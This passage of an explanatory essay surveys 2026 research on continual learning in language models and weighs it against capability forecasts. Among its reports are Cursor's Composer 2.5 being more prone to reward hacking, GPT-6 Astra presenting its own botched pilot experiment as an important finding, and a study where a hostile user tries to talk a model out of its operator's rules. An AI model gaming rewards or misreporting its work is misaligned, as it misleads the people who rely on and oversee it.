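Shenfeld and colleagues then trained one model on chemistry questions, tool use and medical questions in turn. With their method, the model learned each skill and kept the earlier ones. With ordinary fine-tuning, it began to lose each skill as soon as training on the next one started. They also taught a model about natural disasters of 2025, which happened after its training data ended. It answered 89% of the questions with every detail right, compared with 80% after ordinary fine-tuning on questions and answers, and 9% after training on the articles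 alone. On questions that required the new facts without mentioning them, such as which countries needed humanitarian aid that year, it scored 98%, compared with 80% for ordinary fine-tuning. This result is relevant to the reversal curse and similar failures because it suggests that weights can store a fact in a form the model can use elsewhere.

In another test, a reasoning model was trained on medical examples that gave only final answers. Ordinary fine-tuning made it write less and reduced its accuracy from 31.2% to 23.5%. Self-distillation kept most of its reasoning and raised its accuracy to 43.7%.

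Self-distillation takes about two and a half times the computation of ordinary fine-tuning and four times as long. Some forgetting remains, and the student sometimes picks up a phrase such as "Based on the text" even when it was given no text. The method also depends on how well the model learns in context. It did worse than ordinary fine-tuning at three billion parameters, four points better at seven billion, and seven points better at 14 billion.

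Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *One Student, Many Teachers*, found the same weakness in a model with 1.7 billion parameters. Self-distillation raised its mathematics score from 16.4% to 67.0% but lowered its tool-use score from 7.2% to 4.1%. They argue that a teacher that has seen the answer tends to justify it instead of working it out, and that the student then learns to reason backwards. However, Shenfeld and colleagues checked 50 of their own teacher's answers by hand and found valid reasoning in all of them. Ma and colleagues replace the example shown to the teacher with a soft prompt, a short series of trained embeddings placed before each question. A student that learned four subjects from four such teachers averaged 56.2%, compared with 34.0% for self-distillation from examples.

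If self-distillation keeps improving with scale, the largest models should gain the most from it. In-context learning and weight updates would also be less like rival approaches, because a model that learns well in context provides the best training signal for updating its own weights.

### Changing only a few memory slots

Lin and colleagues try to store new facts outside the weights that old abilities depend on. They replace an ordinary layer in the middle of a 1.3-billion-parameter model with a memory layer, a table of a million slots. Each slot has a key and a value, as in attention, but these are weights learned in training. For each token, each of the layer's four heads reads the 32 slots whose keys match best.

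Updating every slot that a new fact touches still causes forgetting, because some of those slots also serve grammar and other general purposes. The method therefore gives each slot $i$ a score, borrowed from the way search engines find the distinctive words in a document:

$$\text{score}(i) = \frac{c(i)}{\sum_j c(j)} \cdot \log\frac{|B| + 1}{|B_i| + 1},$$

where $c(i)$ counts how often the new material reads the slot, $|B|$ is the number of batches in a sample of general text, and $|B_i|$ is the number of those batches that read the slot. In the experiments $|B|$ was 1,000. A slot that every general batch uses scores zero, since $\log(1001/1001) = 0$. Training changes only the 500 slots with the highest scores. In the two-weight model, this would be like adding a slot that only the input (1,0) reads and storing a correction of −1 in it. Both answers would then be right.

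A model with a memory layer learned 1,000 trivia facts one after another, each in many different wordings. Its score on a separate set of general-knowledge questions fell by 11%, compared with 71% for a model that learned the same facts with LoRA and 89% for one that learned them with full fine-tuning. Part of the memory layer's advantage came from using a simpler optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. But the memory layer also forgot less when all three methods used the same optimizer, and the simpler optimizer made the other two methods learn less.

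Changing only a few weights doesn't by itself prevent forgetting. In their study of reinforcement learning, Shenfeld and colleagues found that the sparsity of an update did not reliably predict forgetting. Lin and colleagues also found that the model forgot more when they changed the same number of slots but chose them only by how often the model read them while processing the new facts.

The test covers facts, which an AI system could also look up in its notes. Lin and colleagues would like agents to get better at programming from experience, where looking things up is a poor substitute for learning, but they have not shown that their method can do this. Their model also had its memory layer from the start of training. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) adds such layers to already trained models and again reports fast learning with little forgetting, while full fine-tuning taught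 the models little and badly damaged their mathematical reasoning.

### A second network that writes the update

All these methods still need a round of training for each thing the model learns. Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues (2026), in *Doc-to-LoRA*, do the training in advance. They train a second network, called a hypernetwork, that reads a document and immediately writes a LoRA adapter for the language model. With the adapter switched on, the model should answer questions about the document as if it still had it in context. If $c$ is the document and $H_\phi(c)$ is the adapter, training adjusts the hypernetwork's own weights $\phi$ to minimize

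$$\mathbb{E}_{c,x,y}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_\theta(y \mid c, x)\,\big\|\,p_{\theta + H_\phi(c)}(y \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

over a large number of documents. The language model's weights $\theta$ stay fixed throughout.

The main tests used Gemma 2, a small Google model with two billion parameters. On SQuAD, a set of questions about short passages, it reached 82.5% of the score it got with the passage in context, and writing the adapter took less than a second. A smaller comparison on 100 questions shows how much time this saves over distilling each passage separately:

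| Method | Share of the in-context score | Time per passage |
|---|---|---|
| Doc-to-LoRA | 87% | 0.09 seconds |
| Distillation with 20 practice questions | 51% | 2 minutes |
| Distillation with 100 practice questions | 65% | 10.5 minutes |
| Distillation on the test question itself | 99% | 9 seconds |

The last row is an upper bound, because it depends on knowing the user's question in advance, which is impossible in practice. On longer documents, the results ranged from 86% of the in-context score on one benchmark to about half on two others. The method can also handle texts longer than the model's context window. Gemma 2 can read 8,000 tokens, but with adapters made from successive parts of a text, it could recall a number hidden among 40,000 tokens.

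An adapter can interfere with what the model knew before. Charakorn and colleagues generated one from the sentence "You are a useful assistant." and then asked the model SQuAD questions without their passages. Its score fell from 0.20 to 0.10, although the sentence contains nothing that could contradict an answer. They suspect that the hypernetwork had learned to treat every question as being about the document, because every training question was. Adding unrelated questions to the training might help. Without a fix, an AI clerk that switched on an adapter for Harrow's contract might get worse at everything else until it switched the adapter off.

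Training the hypernetwork took about five days on eight of Nvidia's H200 chips, and a new language model needs a new hypernetwork. *Internalizer* (2026) shares most of the network between models, so less has to be trained for each new one. It also applies the idea to DeepSeek V4 Flash, which has 284 billion parameters. The network wrote an adapter from an unfamiliar document of up to 4,096 tokens. With the adapter and no document in the context, the model correctly predicted 84.9% of the document's tokens, each from the ones before it, compared with about 63% without the adapter. This result doesn't show that the model can use what the document says, because the reversal curse shows that a model can repeat a text without being able to use its content. The paper presents the network as a base for further training on real tasks.

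Other researchers have begun to produce adapters from code repositories and written skills. *vSFT* (2026) updates an agent's weights each time a supervisor corrects it, using the supervisor's spoken-style comments. This is much closer to how Patel's editors learn than training on a set of questions about a document.

### Weights that change while the model reads

Test-time training goes further and makes small weight updates as the model works through an input. Feng, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *In-Place Test-Time Training*, do this with weights that a language model already has. In each of the layers they choose, one matrix $W$ changes while everything else stays frozen. The model reads a chunk of 512 or 1,024 tokens with the current matrix, then updates it before the next chunk:

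$$W_{i+1} = W_i + \eta\,\hat{V}_i^{\top} Z_i,$$

where $Z_i$ holds the layer's activations for chunk $i$ and $\hat{V}_i$ holds targets built largely from the tokens that come next. The update therefore stores what tended to follow what, which is useful for predicting the rest of the text. It is a running sum, like the one that lets linear attention discard old examples.

Feng and colleagues gave two copies of a four-billion-parameter Qwen model the same further training, one with these updates and one without. On RULER, a set of tests of finding and tracking information in long texts, the copy with updates scored 77.0% at 128,000 tokens, against 74.8% for the other. At 4,000 tokens it scored slightly lower, 96.1% against 96.6%. The gain is modest, and nothing the model learns from the updates lasts, because the matrix returns to its original state after each document. A firm could save the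 changed matrix instead, but then the updates from every document would accumulate in it, and Feng and colleagues did not test how long the model would stay reliable.

Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues (2025), in *Nested Learning*, describe such updates as a form of in-context learning, since what they add disappears with the context. In their view an ordinary transformer has only two speeds. Attention changes with every token, while the layers that store knowledge never change after training. Their model, Hope, fills the gap with a series of blocks that update at different rates. Block $\ell$ waits for $C_\ell$ tokens and then takes one step based on all of them:

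$$\theta_\ell \leftarrow \theta_\ell - \eta_\ell \sum_{t\,\in\,\text{last } C_\ell \text{ tokens}} \nabla L(\theta_\ell; x_t).$$

One block of weights might update every 512 tokens and another every 2,048. When a fast block overwrites some knowledge, a slower one may still hold it, and in some versions the fast block can recover it. This resembles the theory that the hippocampus learns quickly and the neocortex slowly, but with more than two speeds.

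In one test, the researchers converted Llama 3 models to this design and had them learn to translate from Manchu and then from Kalamang, two languages with very few speakers. A standard model that learned both from its context lost most of its gains. Hope with three extra levels of memory did almost as well as the standard model did when it learned each language separately. It also did better than elastic weight consolidation at learning to sort customers' requests into new categories.

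When the researchers trained small models from scratch, Hope did better than a standard transformer on general language tests, but it found a long random code in 16,000 tokens of text only 24.8% of the time, against 40.8% for the transformer. A compressed memory loses exact details, as people do. The largest model trained from scratch for the general tests had 1.3 billion parameters, and learning two languages is a much smaller test than working in a job for months. The experiments don't show whether the slower blocks would keep what matters for a year, which an employer would want to know.

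### Cursor's coding model

Cursor, the code-editor company whose Tab model learns from use, also updates its coding model, Composer, from usage data as often as every five hours. Besides its commercial advantage, this short cycle keeps the updates close to the model's own outputs, because the data come from a model almost identical to the one being trained.

Cursor also uses a form of self-distillation. The Indian Express' *Cursor launches Composer 2.5 model for long-running AI coding tasks* (2026) describes how the company trained Composer 2.5, which it released in May. When the model tried to use a tool that didn't exist, for example, the trainers inserted a short reminder of the available tools at that point in the record. The model with the reminder then served as the teacher for the model without it. This corrects a single bad step in a long task, whereas one score for the whole task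 would make it hard to tell which step went wrong.

Composer still does not learn the way an employee does. Every user gets the same weights, so the model can learn what programmers in general accept but not what one firm prefers. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (2026) makes the same criticism of continual learning research in general, which usually studies one changing model that everyone shares, whereas each person's brain learns from that person's life. Cursor's engineers also run the learning process from outside the model, as Byrnes said some code around a model might.

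No similar general-purpose model seems to have been released to the public. As of early December 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not appear to have announced a leading model whose weights keep changing as people use it. In February, Amodei estimated that Anthropic had a good chance of succeeding within a year or two, and that period has not yet ended.

### What to learn, and for whom

Even a method that never caused forgetting would need something to learn from. Programming gives unusually clear feedback, because code either passes its tests or fails them, and a programmer visibly keeps or rejects a change. Most conversations don't give such clear feedback. If a manager answers the AI clerk's report with "fine, thanks", the report may have been good, or the manager may not have read it. A correction can also be ambiguous. "Round this one up" might apply to one invoice, to one supplier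 or to all future work, and updating the weights requires choosing one of these meanings. Self-distillation learns from expert examples, and Shenfeld and colleagues leave learning from noisy examples and users' conversations to future research.

Learning for each customer separately also costs money, though how much depends on what changes. A full copy of Llama 3 70B takes about 140 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, so separate copies for a million users would take 140,000 terabytes. They would also be slow to serve, because a company saves computation by running many users' requests through the same weights together. An adapter of the kind Doc-to-LoRA writes would be far smaller. At rank 8, for one matrix in each of the model's 80 layers, it would take

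$$80 \times 8 \times (28{,}672 + 8{,}192) \times 2 \approx 47 \text{ million bytes},$$

where 28,672 and 8,192 are the dimensions of the matrix. That is 47 megabytes, as much as the same model's KV cache needs for 144 tokens. A million of them would fit in 47 terabytes, so storage need not stand in the way of personal weights. Somebody would still have to compute and test the updates.

Separate adapters also help with privacy. If a company trained one shared model on every customer's work, a competitor might be able to extract Harrow's prices by asking the right questions. A separate adapter can stay with the firm whose data trained it, and the firm can delete the adapter when it stops being a customer. But if a former employee asks the firm to erase their details, removing them from the adapter is much harder than deleting a line of notes. The surest remedy is to retrain the adapter without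 those details, which requires the firm to have kept the rest of the data.

Finally, a model that learns from its work can also learn mistakes. In self-distillation, the teacher treats every example it receives as correct, so the model can learn to repeat a clerk's wrong entry. If it then produces more such entries and later trains on them, the error can be reinforced. A model trained on scores can also learn reward hacking, which means finding ways to score well without doing the task. Cursor warned that Composer 2.5 was more prone to this, blamed the large number of artificial tasks in its training, and said its engineers needed monitoring tools to catch the problem. Repeated updates may also unintentionally weaken a model's safety training.

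Testing each update before release catches some of this, and Cursor has one main model to test. A company with a million adapters would have to test them automatically, mostly on work that its own staff have never seen. It could also keep earlier versions and restore one when something went wrong. But if an error took three months to notice, restoring the version from before it would also erase everything else the customer's model had learned in those months.

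## Prompt, memory and weight methods compared on the same tasks

Researchers usually test prompts, memories and weight updates on different tasks, which makes the methods hard to compare. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (Harrington, Saxena and colleagues, 2026) compares eight methods under one protocol. Everything except part of the last test used a single model, Qwen3-8B, with its step-by-step reasoning turned off.

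### Testing every stage after every update

The learner goes through a series of stages in a fixed order, each with its own training material and its own test. Between stages it may change anything, including its weights, its standing instructions or an external memory. After each update the researchers repeat the tests for all the stages, even those the learner has not reached. If $R_{i,j}$ is the score on stage $j$ after training on stage $i$, and $R_{0,j}$ is the score before any training, then for $K$ stages

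$$\text{BWT} = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k=1}^{K-1}(R_{K,k} - R_{k,k}), \qquad \text{FWT} = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k=2}^{K}(R_{k-1,k} - R_{0,k}).$$

BWT, or backward transfer, measures what later training did to earlier skills, and a negative value means forgetting. FWT, or forward transfer, measures how much earlier training helped with a stage before the learner had trained on it. Suppose a clerk learns to check invoices and then expense claims, with these invented scores:

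| | Invoices | Expense claims |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30% | 20% |
| After training on invoices | 70% | 28% |
| After training on expense claims | 55% | 65% |

Backward transfer is 55 − 70 = −15 points, and forward transfer is 28 − 20 = +8. The scores themselves matter as much as these two averages, because neither average includes the rise from 28% to 65% on expense claims, which the firm would probably care about most. A model that never learned anything would get zero for both, and so would appear to forget less than this one.

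### How the methods learn

GEPA and ACE change only the text the model reads. GEPA runs the model on some tasks, uses a language model to criticize the attempts in words and rewrite the prompt, and keeps the prompts that score best. ACE maintains a playbook of short tips, adding new ones after each round of work and dropping those that don't help.

GRPO is a form of reinforcement learning that changes the weights. The model answers the same question several times, and training makes each answer more or less likely according to how its reward $r_i$ compares with the average for the group of $G$ answers:

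$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} r_j.$$

If two answers out of eight are right and earn a reward of 1, each right answer gets +0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. (Some versions, including the one Harrington and colleagues used, then divide by the spread of the rewards.) If all eight are wrong, every $A_i$ is zero and the model learns nothing from that question.

Cartridges compress text into a small KV cache. The model writes thousands of questions and answers about the text, and training adjusts the cache until the model responds much as it would with the full text in its context. The model's weights stay fixed, and the software loads the trained cache before each question.

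The other four methods are ordinary fine-tuning, self-distillation, In-Place Test-Time Training, and SDPO, which in this study learns from pairs of better and worse answers.

### Four kinds of change

The first test had three unrelated tasks in sequence: using software tools, answering numerical questions about company finances, and answering biology questions. GEPA gained almost 40 points on finance, then lost nearly all of them when it moved on to biology. ACE had the same problem, but less severely. Self-distillation was the only method that finished at or above its starting score on all three tasks. Cartridges and In-Place Test-Time Training showed no steady improvement. The scoring may exaggerate the forgetting, because each task required its own answer format and any other format scored zero. A prompt rewritten for biology could fail at finance just because it had lost the formatting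 instructions for finance answers.

The second test used facts that changed on Wikipedia between November 2025 and February 2026, and facts that stayed the same. On a scale from 0 to 1, GEPA scored highest on changed facts, with 0.18 in the first period and 0.24 in the last, but its score on unchanged facts fell from 0.32 to 0.26. Self-distillation caused a larger drop on unchanged facts, from about 0.30 to 0.15. GRPO averaged 1.6 points above the untrained model on changed facts, with a best gain of 6.2, and was the only weight method that did not improve on one kind of fact while getting worse on the other.

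Much of that damage seems to have come from the data. Many Wikipedia edits only reformat an entry, so Harrington and colleagues built a cleaner set of real changes and scored answers with partial credit. On that set, ordinary fine-tuning and self-distillation no longer harmed the model's knowledge of unchanged facts, but they didn't teach it the changed ones either. GRPO scored about 0.22 in the last period, compared with 0.17 for the untrained model.

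It is also unclear whether the 50 changed facts in each test were among the 500 used for training. If they weren't, a model could hardly have worked them out from the training facts, so only small gains should be expected. GEPA may have had an unfair advantage, because its reward came from the validation facts and the paper lists no separate test set.

In the third test, the model read companies' annual reports from 2015 to 2020, one year at a time, and predicted whether each share price would rise or fall over the next 30 days. The untrained model was right about half the time. GEPA, ACE and GRPO got worse at predicting future years. Self-distillation stayed near 50% on past years but rose to about 62% on future ones, while Cartridges stayed between 55% and 58% on both. The 62% is weak evidence because each year had only 50 test reports and, by the end, only one future year was left. Random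 guessing would get at least 31 out of 50 right about 6% of the time, and comparing eight methods made it more likely that at least one would score that high by chance.

The fourth test is the closest to office work. An agent carried out chains of steps in a copy of Gmail, such as creating a label, renaming it and applying it to a particular email, and every step had to succeed. With an ACE playbook, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model completed 46.5% of three-step chains, up from 32.4%. Qwen3-8B completed no chains of three or more steps before it was fine-tuned on successful runs, mostly by the larger model. After fine-tuning, it completed 40.0% of three-step chains and 6.7% of ten-step chains.

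These results don't show which approach is better, because the two models differ and the fine-tuned one learned from a stronger agent, not from its own experience. ACE also had no separate test chains, so its playbook was at least partly helping with tasks it had already covered. Such a playbook would still be useful in an office, where many tasks recur.

### Is prompting alone insufficient?

Harrington and colleagues conclude that prompt-based methods are not enough on their own in most of these situations, "calling for actual learning". Their results better support another of their conclusions, that no single method handles every kind of change. GEPA failed on the sequence of unrelated tasks and on the annual reports, but it did best at taking in new facts. ACE helped in the mail application. GRPO also failed on the annual reports. Self-distillation did well on the reports but could not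 update facts.

The researchers also had to adapt several methods, and the changes may explain some of the failures. In the original self-distillation method, the teacher is the model with an expert's example in its context. Here the teacher is the model as it was after the previous stage, so training pulls the model back towards its earlier outputs. This version is likely to learn new facts poorly, although the original method learned them well. The weight methods also got very little training, only about 16 updates per stage.

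The prompt methods had a handicap too. GEPA carried a single prompt from one stage to the next, and the protocol gave it no examples from earlier stages to check its edits against. In practice, a firm would keep its instructions for invoices when it wrote new ones for expense claims. None of the methods searched a database, although that is the usual way to give a frozen model new facts.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From a Prompt to Repertoires*, tested a fix called EFRE on the same three unrelated tasks with the same model. EFRE keeps up to 50 prompts, each with a few recent examples that it handled successfully. It accepts an edit to a prompt only if the edited version still does well enough on those examples. If the edit fails, EFRE tries to adapt another prompt, and if none works, it writes a new one. For each question, the model picks the prompt that suits it.

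After the biology stage, EFRE lost 1.6 points on finance, whereas GEPA lost 25.1. EFRE's final average over the three tasks was 58.75%, 7.5 points higher than GRPO's. The comparison with GRPO slightly favors EFRE, because standard GRPO has no old examples to help it retain what it learned. But the results show that the forgetting in the first test came largely from using one prompt for everything, not that text is a poor place to store what a model learns.

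### When the tasks share an environment

An employee's tasks are usually related to one another, unlike biology and company finance. In *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*, Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3.5-9B on 109 tasks in four environments: a code repository, a set of office apps, a simulated laboratory and a database. They scored the agent's 16 attempts at each new task before it could learn from them, so a good score had to come from experience with earlier tasks.

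Without learning, the agent succeeded 28.8% of the time. GRPO raised this to 37.0%. Keeping complete records of past successful attempts in the context instead raised it to 49.4%, and doing both gave 51.6%. The last gain is small compared with the uncertainty in the averages, but adding GRPO raised the average under all four rules tested for choosing which records to keep.

With past attempts in its context, the agent stopped looking up things it had already found, such as how an app worked. But it also stopped checking its work, and on the database tasks it increasingly submitted a repair without running any queries first. When the researchers added GRPO, the agent went back to running queries and still made few unnecessary lookups. Mirtaheri and colleagues warn that they haven't shown that the extra checks caused the higher scores. Still, it is plausible that records are useful for supplying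 facts about a workplace, but that rewards work better for correcting bad habits.

Two other studies fit that explanation. In *CLaaS*, Fallah, Naihin and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to obey its operator's rules while another model, playing a hostile user, kept finding new ways to talk it out of them. Examples in context didn't help, as the model followed the rules 24.1% of the time with them and 27.2% without. The best weight method, a version of SDPO that distils from a copy of the model with extra feedback in its context, reached 75.2%. In Mirtaheri and colleagues' experiments, SDPO alone scored slightly lower than the model did without learning, so the task seems to matter more than the algorithm.

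*WHALE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared weight updates with automatic improvement of the harness, the program around a model that writes its prompts, handles its tools and decides when it should stop. On questions that required searching Wikipedia, the two methods performed about equally well, but the harness search needed only about 6% as many attempts by the model. In mathematics, weight updates reached 15.42% and harness changes 0.42%. The small model kept writing until it ran out of room in 95.8% of its answers. Weight training cut this to 30.8%, while instructions and limits in the harness couldn't fix it. Alternating between the two methods worked best on both tasks.

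The table gives the best result for each approach where the studies allow a comparison:

| Study | Task | Text or harness only | Weights only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mirtaheri and colleagues | Related agent tasks | 49.4% | 37.0% | 51.6% |
| Fallah and colleagues | Keeping rules under attack | 24.1% | 75.2% | not tested |
| Kim and colleagues | Mathematics | 0.42% | 15.42% | 28.33% |

Prompts can also make weight training less harmful. *Learning, Fast and Slow* (Tiwari, Sareen and colleagues, 2026) alternated GEPA with reinforcement learning, so that the prompt held the details of a task and the weights had less to learn. One model was trained on fact-checking, then on predicting the output of programs, then on physics. In the program stage, reinforcement learning alone improved its score by 2.6 points, compared with 21.3 for the combination. In another test, a model first trained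 on mathematics by reinforcement learning alone could hardly learn fact-checking afterwards, while one trained with the combination learned it about as well as a fresh model. This is some evidence that a language model can lose plasticity after one long round of training.

### Evidence from stronger models

Most of these results on text and weights come from models with fewer than ten billion parameters, which learn less well from context than the leading models do. The closest thing to a test on a much larger model is in *SIA* (2026), which adapted gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model more than ten times that size, to a legal benchmark. The model initially scored 13.5%. Improving the harness raised the score to 50.0%, and updating the weights as well raised it to 70.1%. Weight updates therefore still added a good deal for the larger model, although *SIA* did not test them alone.

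Tests on the leading closed models compare only different kinds of memory. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) measures how much of the possible improvement a system achieves through experience. A system that scores 40 out of 100 without memory and 52 with it has gained 12 of a possible 60 points, or 20%. With GPT-5.4, keeping the whole history in context achieved 20.1%, and ACE achieved 8.6% at more than three times the cost. The best system, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its whole history in context, achieved 25.4%. A common failure was to stick with an early mistake after feedback had exposed it.

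Better prompt methods do help stronger models. On the same benchmark with GPT-5.6-Luna, Liu and colleagues report average scores of 36.3 for EFRE, 29.5 for GEPA and 22.2 for learning from examples in context. A larger test of professional work, *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), arranges 120 tasks as ladders of five assignments, in which later assignments build on earlier ones. Claude Opus 5, working in Claude Code with frozen weights and a memory that lasted from task to task, did best, passing 47.7% of the assignments. The score doesn't show how much of the shortfall comes from the frozen weights, since some of the assignments may just be too hard.

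Nobody appears to have published the comparison most relevant to the dispute, in which a leading model does months of related work, once with good notes alone and once with good notes and weight updates. It would probably have to come from one of the companies that own the leading closed models, because outside researchers can't freely retrain them.

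## What the gap means for capability forecasts

Until somebody runs such a test, forecasters have to use what AI systems can already do to judge how much continual learning matters. In autumn 2026, AI systems proved some of the hardest theorems mathematicians had ever attempted, but the best models from the companies that built those systems still failed at ordinary office tasks.

### The Riemann and Yang–Mills proofs

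On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis he had found with Claude. The hypothesis, from 1859, concerns how prime numbers are distributed. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* reports that two independent groups of Lean specialists confirmed the next day that the proof was correct.

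In October OpenAI had released a computer-checked proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. This is half of another famous problem, and the other half was still open in late November. Douglas, Gross and colleagues, the committee of outside experts that accepted the proof, said OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier human work that the proof builds on.

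Few forecasters expected the Riemann proof so soon. According to Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, forecasts on the site Metaculus put the proof in 2035 just before the announcement, and in the 2040s as recently as July. Terence Tao guessed "maybe 2050" 35 days before the announcement. In March, he had said that a proof would probably need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between two separate areas, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*.

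Alpöge's account of the work is relevant to Byrnes's claim that frozen models can't build new concepts on other new concepts. Alpöge steered Claude towards combining two ideas from a simplified setting, one of them new, and found the right place to apply them. Claude then got ahead of him. One part of the argument repeats an operation called a theta lift many times, and Claude suggested a chain of $\sqrt{X}$ of these lifts for a weighted count of the primes up to $X$. This looks like one new idea built on another, though it is far less than the century of new sciences that Byrnes has in mind.

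The proof would count against Byrnes only if Claude's weights stayed fixed during the work. Alpöge used an internal version of Claude, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). His timeline covers about six weeks, but the passages Mowshowitz quotes contain nothing about notes or about whether Anthropic trained the model further in that time. The same questions apply to the Yang–Mills proof, and no one can answer them by checking a proof with a computer.

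The size of the Riemann proof suggests that Claude relied on external memory. At ten tokens a line, its 17 million lines would fill a million-token context window 170 times, so Claude almost certainly kept most of the finished work in files. Formal mathematics suits this way of working unusually well. Once Lean has checked an intermediate result, Claude can rely on it without rereading its proof, whereas an office worker's old notes may be out of date. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #196* that Anthropic later used Claude to shorten the proof to 76,000 lines, which would fit in a single window at the same rate.

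The project also had one clear continual learner, Alpöge himself, who could remember from week to week which ideas looked promising and who chose the early direction. But his memory can't explain the whole result. According to the Associated Press' *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems*, he said he had not yet mastered much of the surrounding mathematics.

Claude's progress between August and November is also hard to interpret. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) describes an earlier attempt in which an unreleased research version failed to prove the hypothesis but raised the known minimum share of the relevant zeros that satisfy it from 41.6% to 67.2%. Anthropic did not expect the techniques used in that attempt to lead to a full proof. The later success may have come from newly trained weights, better notes, Alpöge's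 guidance or OpenAI's October proof of a weaker version of the hypothesis. If it came from new weights, that would show that Anthropic had improved its model, but not that the model had learned from its own work.

### Epoch's office tasks

Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, tests models on work its own staff do, such as designing graphics and planning research. In *We tried to automate Epoch* (2026), Hong, Burnham and Bye report that the leading models in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements that an employee's work would have to meet. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that in November none of six models met Epoch's standard for employees on any task, though two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two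 roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results.

In their research, the models relied on existing ideas and first attempts, struggled to pick out the key findings, and preferred their own output to better work by people. In October, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment with a token limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. Fable 5.1 received many examples of Epoch's graphic style but still produced a cluttered chart, while an Epoch designer produced a simple one.

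Only some of these failures look like a lack of continual learning. The cluttered chart is the clearest example, because the model had to learn a house style and could not do so from the examples in its context. A careful newcomer should notice the mistake of setting the token limit too low on the first day. Continual learning could make a model's preference for its own work over better human work worse, since the model would be training itself on the wrong examples.

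Some failures also disappear and return between models with the same basic design. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz complains that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but has trouble working out what the user wanted, a fault he thought AI companies had already fixed. If older models, whose weights were also frozen, did better, the likely cause is how OpenAI trained the new one.

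Epoch's test also compares a model attempting separate tasks with people who have had time to learn the job. It doesn't measure how much a model would improve over six months with notes and feedback. Hong, Burnham and Bye have already dropped a basic charting task from the test because Fable 5.1, without any such learning, usually got it right on the first try. Epoch now partly automates that work.

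### What each side would have to concede

Patel can cite Epoch's results to support his complaint that AI can win mathematics prizes but can't edit his videos. He has already conceded that the missing ability delays superintelligence less than he had thought. Byrnes would have to concede more if Claude's weights did stay fixed, because he doubted that frozen models could produce useful new concepts at all.

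People who think broad training and long context are enough can cite the proofs, along with other evidence. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* describes an experiment in which Fable 5.2 coordinated more than 1,000 subagents for eight days and built a working operating system from an empty folder. Fable 5.2 also scored 64.9% at controlling a simulated two-armed robot, compared with 27.6% for Fable 5.1. Anthropic says the model's skill with robots extends to tasks it was never explicitly trained for, which is the kind of generalization Amodei expects.

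But they would have to concede that this breadth has not yet produced acceptable work across one small research group's ordinary tasks. Fable 5.2 also scored only 51.4% on AutomationBench, a benchmark of business workflows, where the leading model scored 53.9%. They can answer that scores are rising quickly. If the October and November tests are comparable, Claude's average rose by 17 points from one release to the next.

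Forecasters should also treat the ARC-AGI-3 result with some care, because the harness, the software around the model, accounts for a large part of it. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on these unfamiliar puzzles with a particularly powerful harness, but 63% with the benchmark's standard one (Fortune, 2026). That was still better than any other public model at the time. Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, said in OpenAI's announcement that Astra used its actions more efficiently than the human baseline on 96% of the levels.

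### The dated forecasts

The main forecasts differ in what they predict as well as when, so they are not as easy to compare as the dates suggest.

| Forecaster | Date | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Patel | June 2025 | Even odds by 2028 that AI can do a small business's taxes from start to finish |
| Patel | June 2025 | Even odds by 2032 that AI can learn any white-collar job as easily and quickly as a person |
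| A co-author of *AI 2027* | 2025 | Even odds of flexible learning on the job by the end of 2028 |
| Greenblatt | 2025 | Even odds of radical change by about 2032 |
| Amodei | February 2026 | A "country of geniuses" in one to three years |
| Patel | November 2026 | Superintelligence by 2030 |

Patel did not consider 2032 a pessimistic forecast. He saw no obvious way to add lasting learning to current models, but pointed out that GPT-1 had come out only seven years earlier. He also expected the yearly chance of AGI to fall after 2030. The computing power used to train leading models had been growing more than fourfold a year, and he thought supplies of chips and electricity could not support such growth for much longer. Progress would then depend mostly on better algorithms. So if lasting learning did not arrive in time, he thought the world might still look fairly normal in the 2040s.

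*AI 2027* is a detailed scenario of rapid AI progress. One of its authors replied that he and Patel seriously disagreed only about learning on the job. He expected AI to surpass human programmers in early 2028 and then speed up AI research, so an innovation that intuitively seems to be as far off as 2032 might arrive later in 2028. On this view, AI can automate research before it learns as people do, and the automated researchers then develop that ability.

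Evidence from October 2026 counts against that last step, at least for the models of the time. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), Owen and Bye describe a test in which AI agents tried to discover a new training method as good as SDPO, one of the weight-updating methods tried for continual learning. The agents had not seen SDPO and had thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. Their best efforts achieved 15% of SDPO's improvement. The test covers only one method, and the Riemann proof six weeks later shows how quickly such results can go out of date. But it is the most direct test yet of whether AI can invent the kind of method the forecast depends on.

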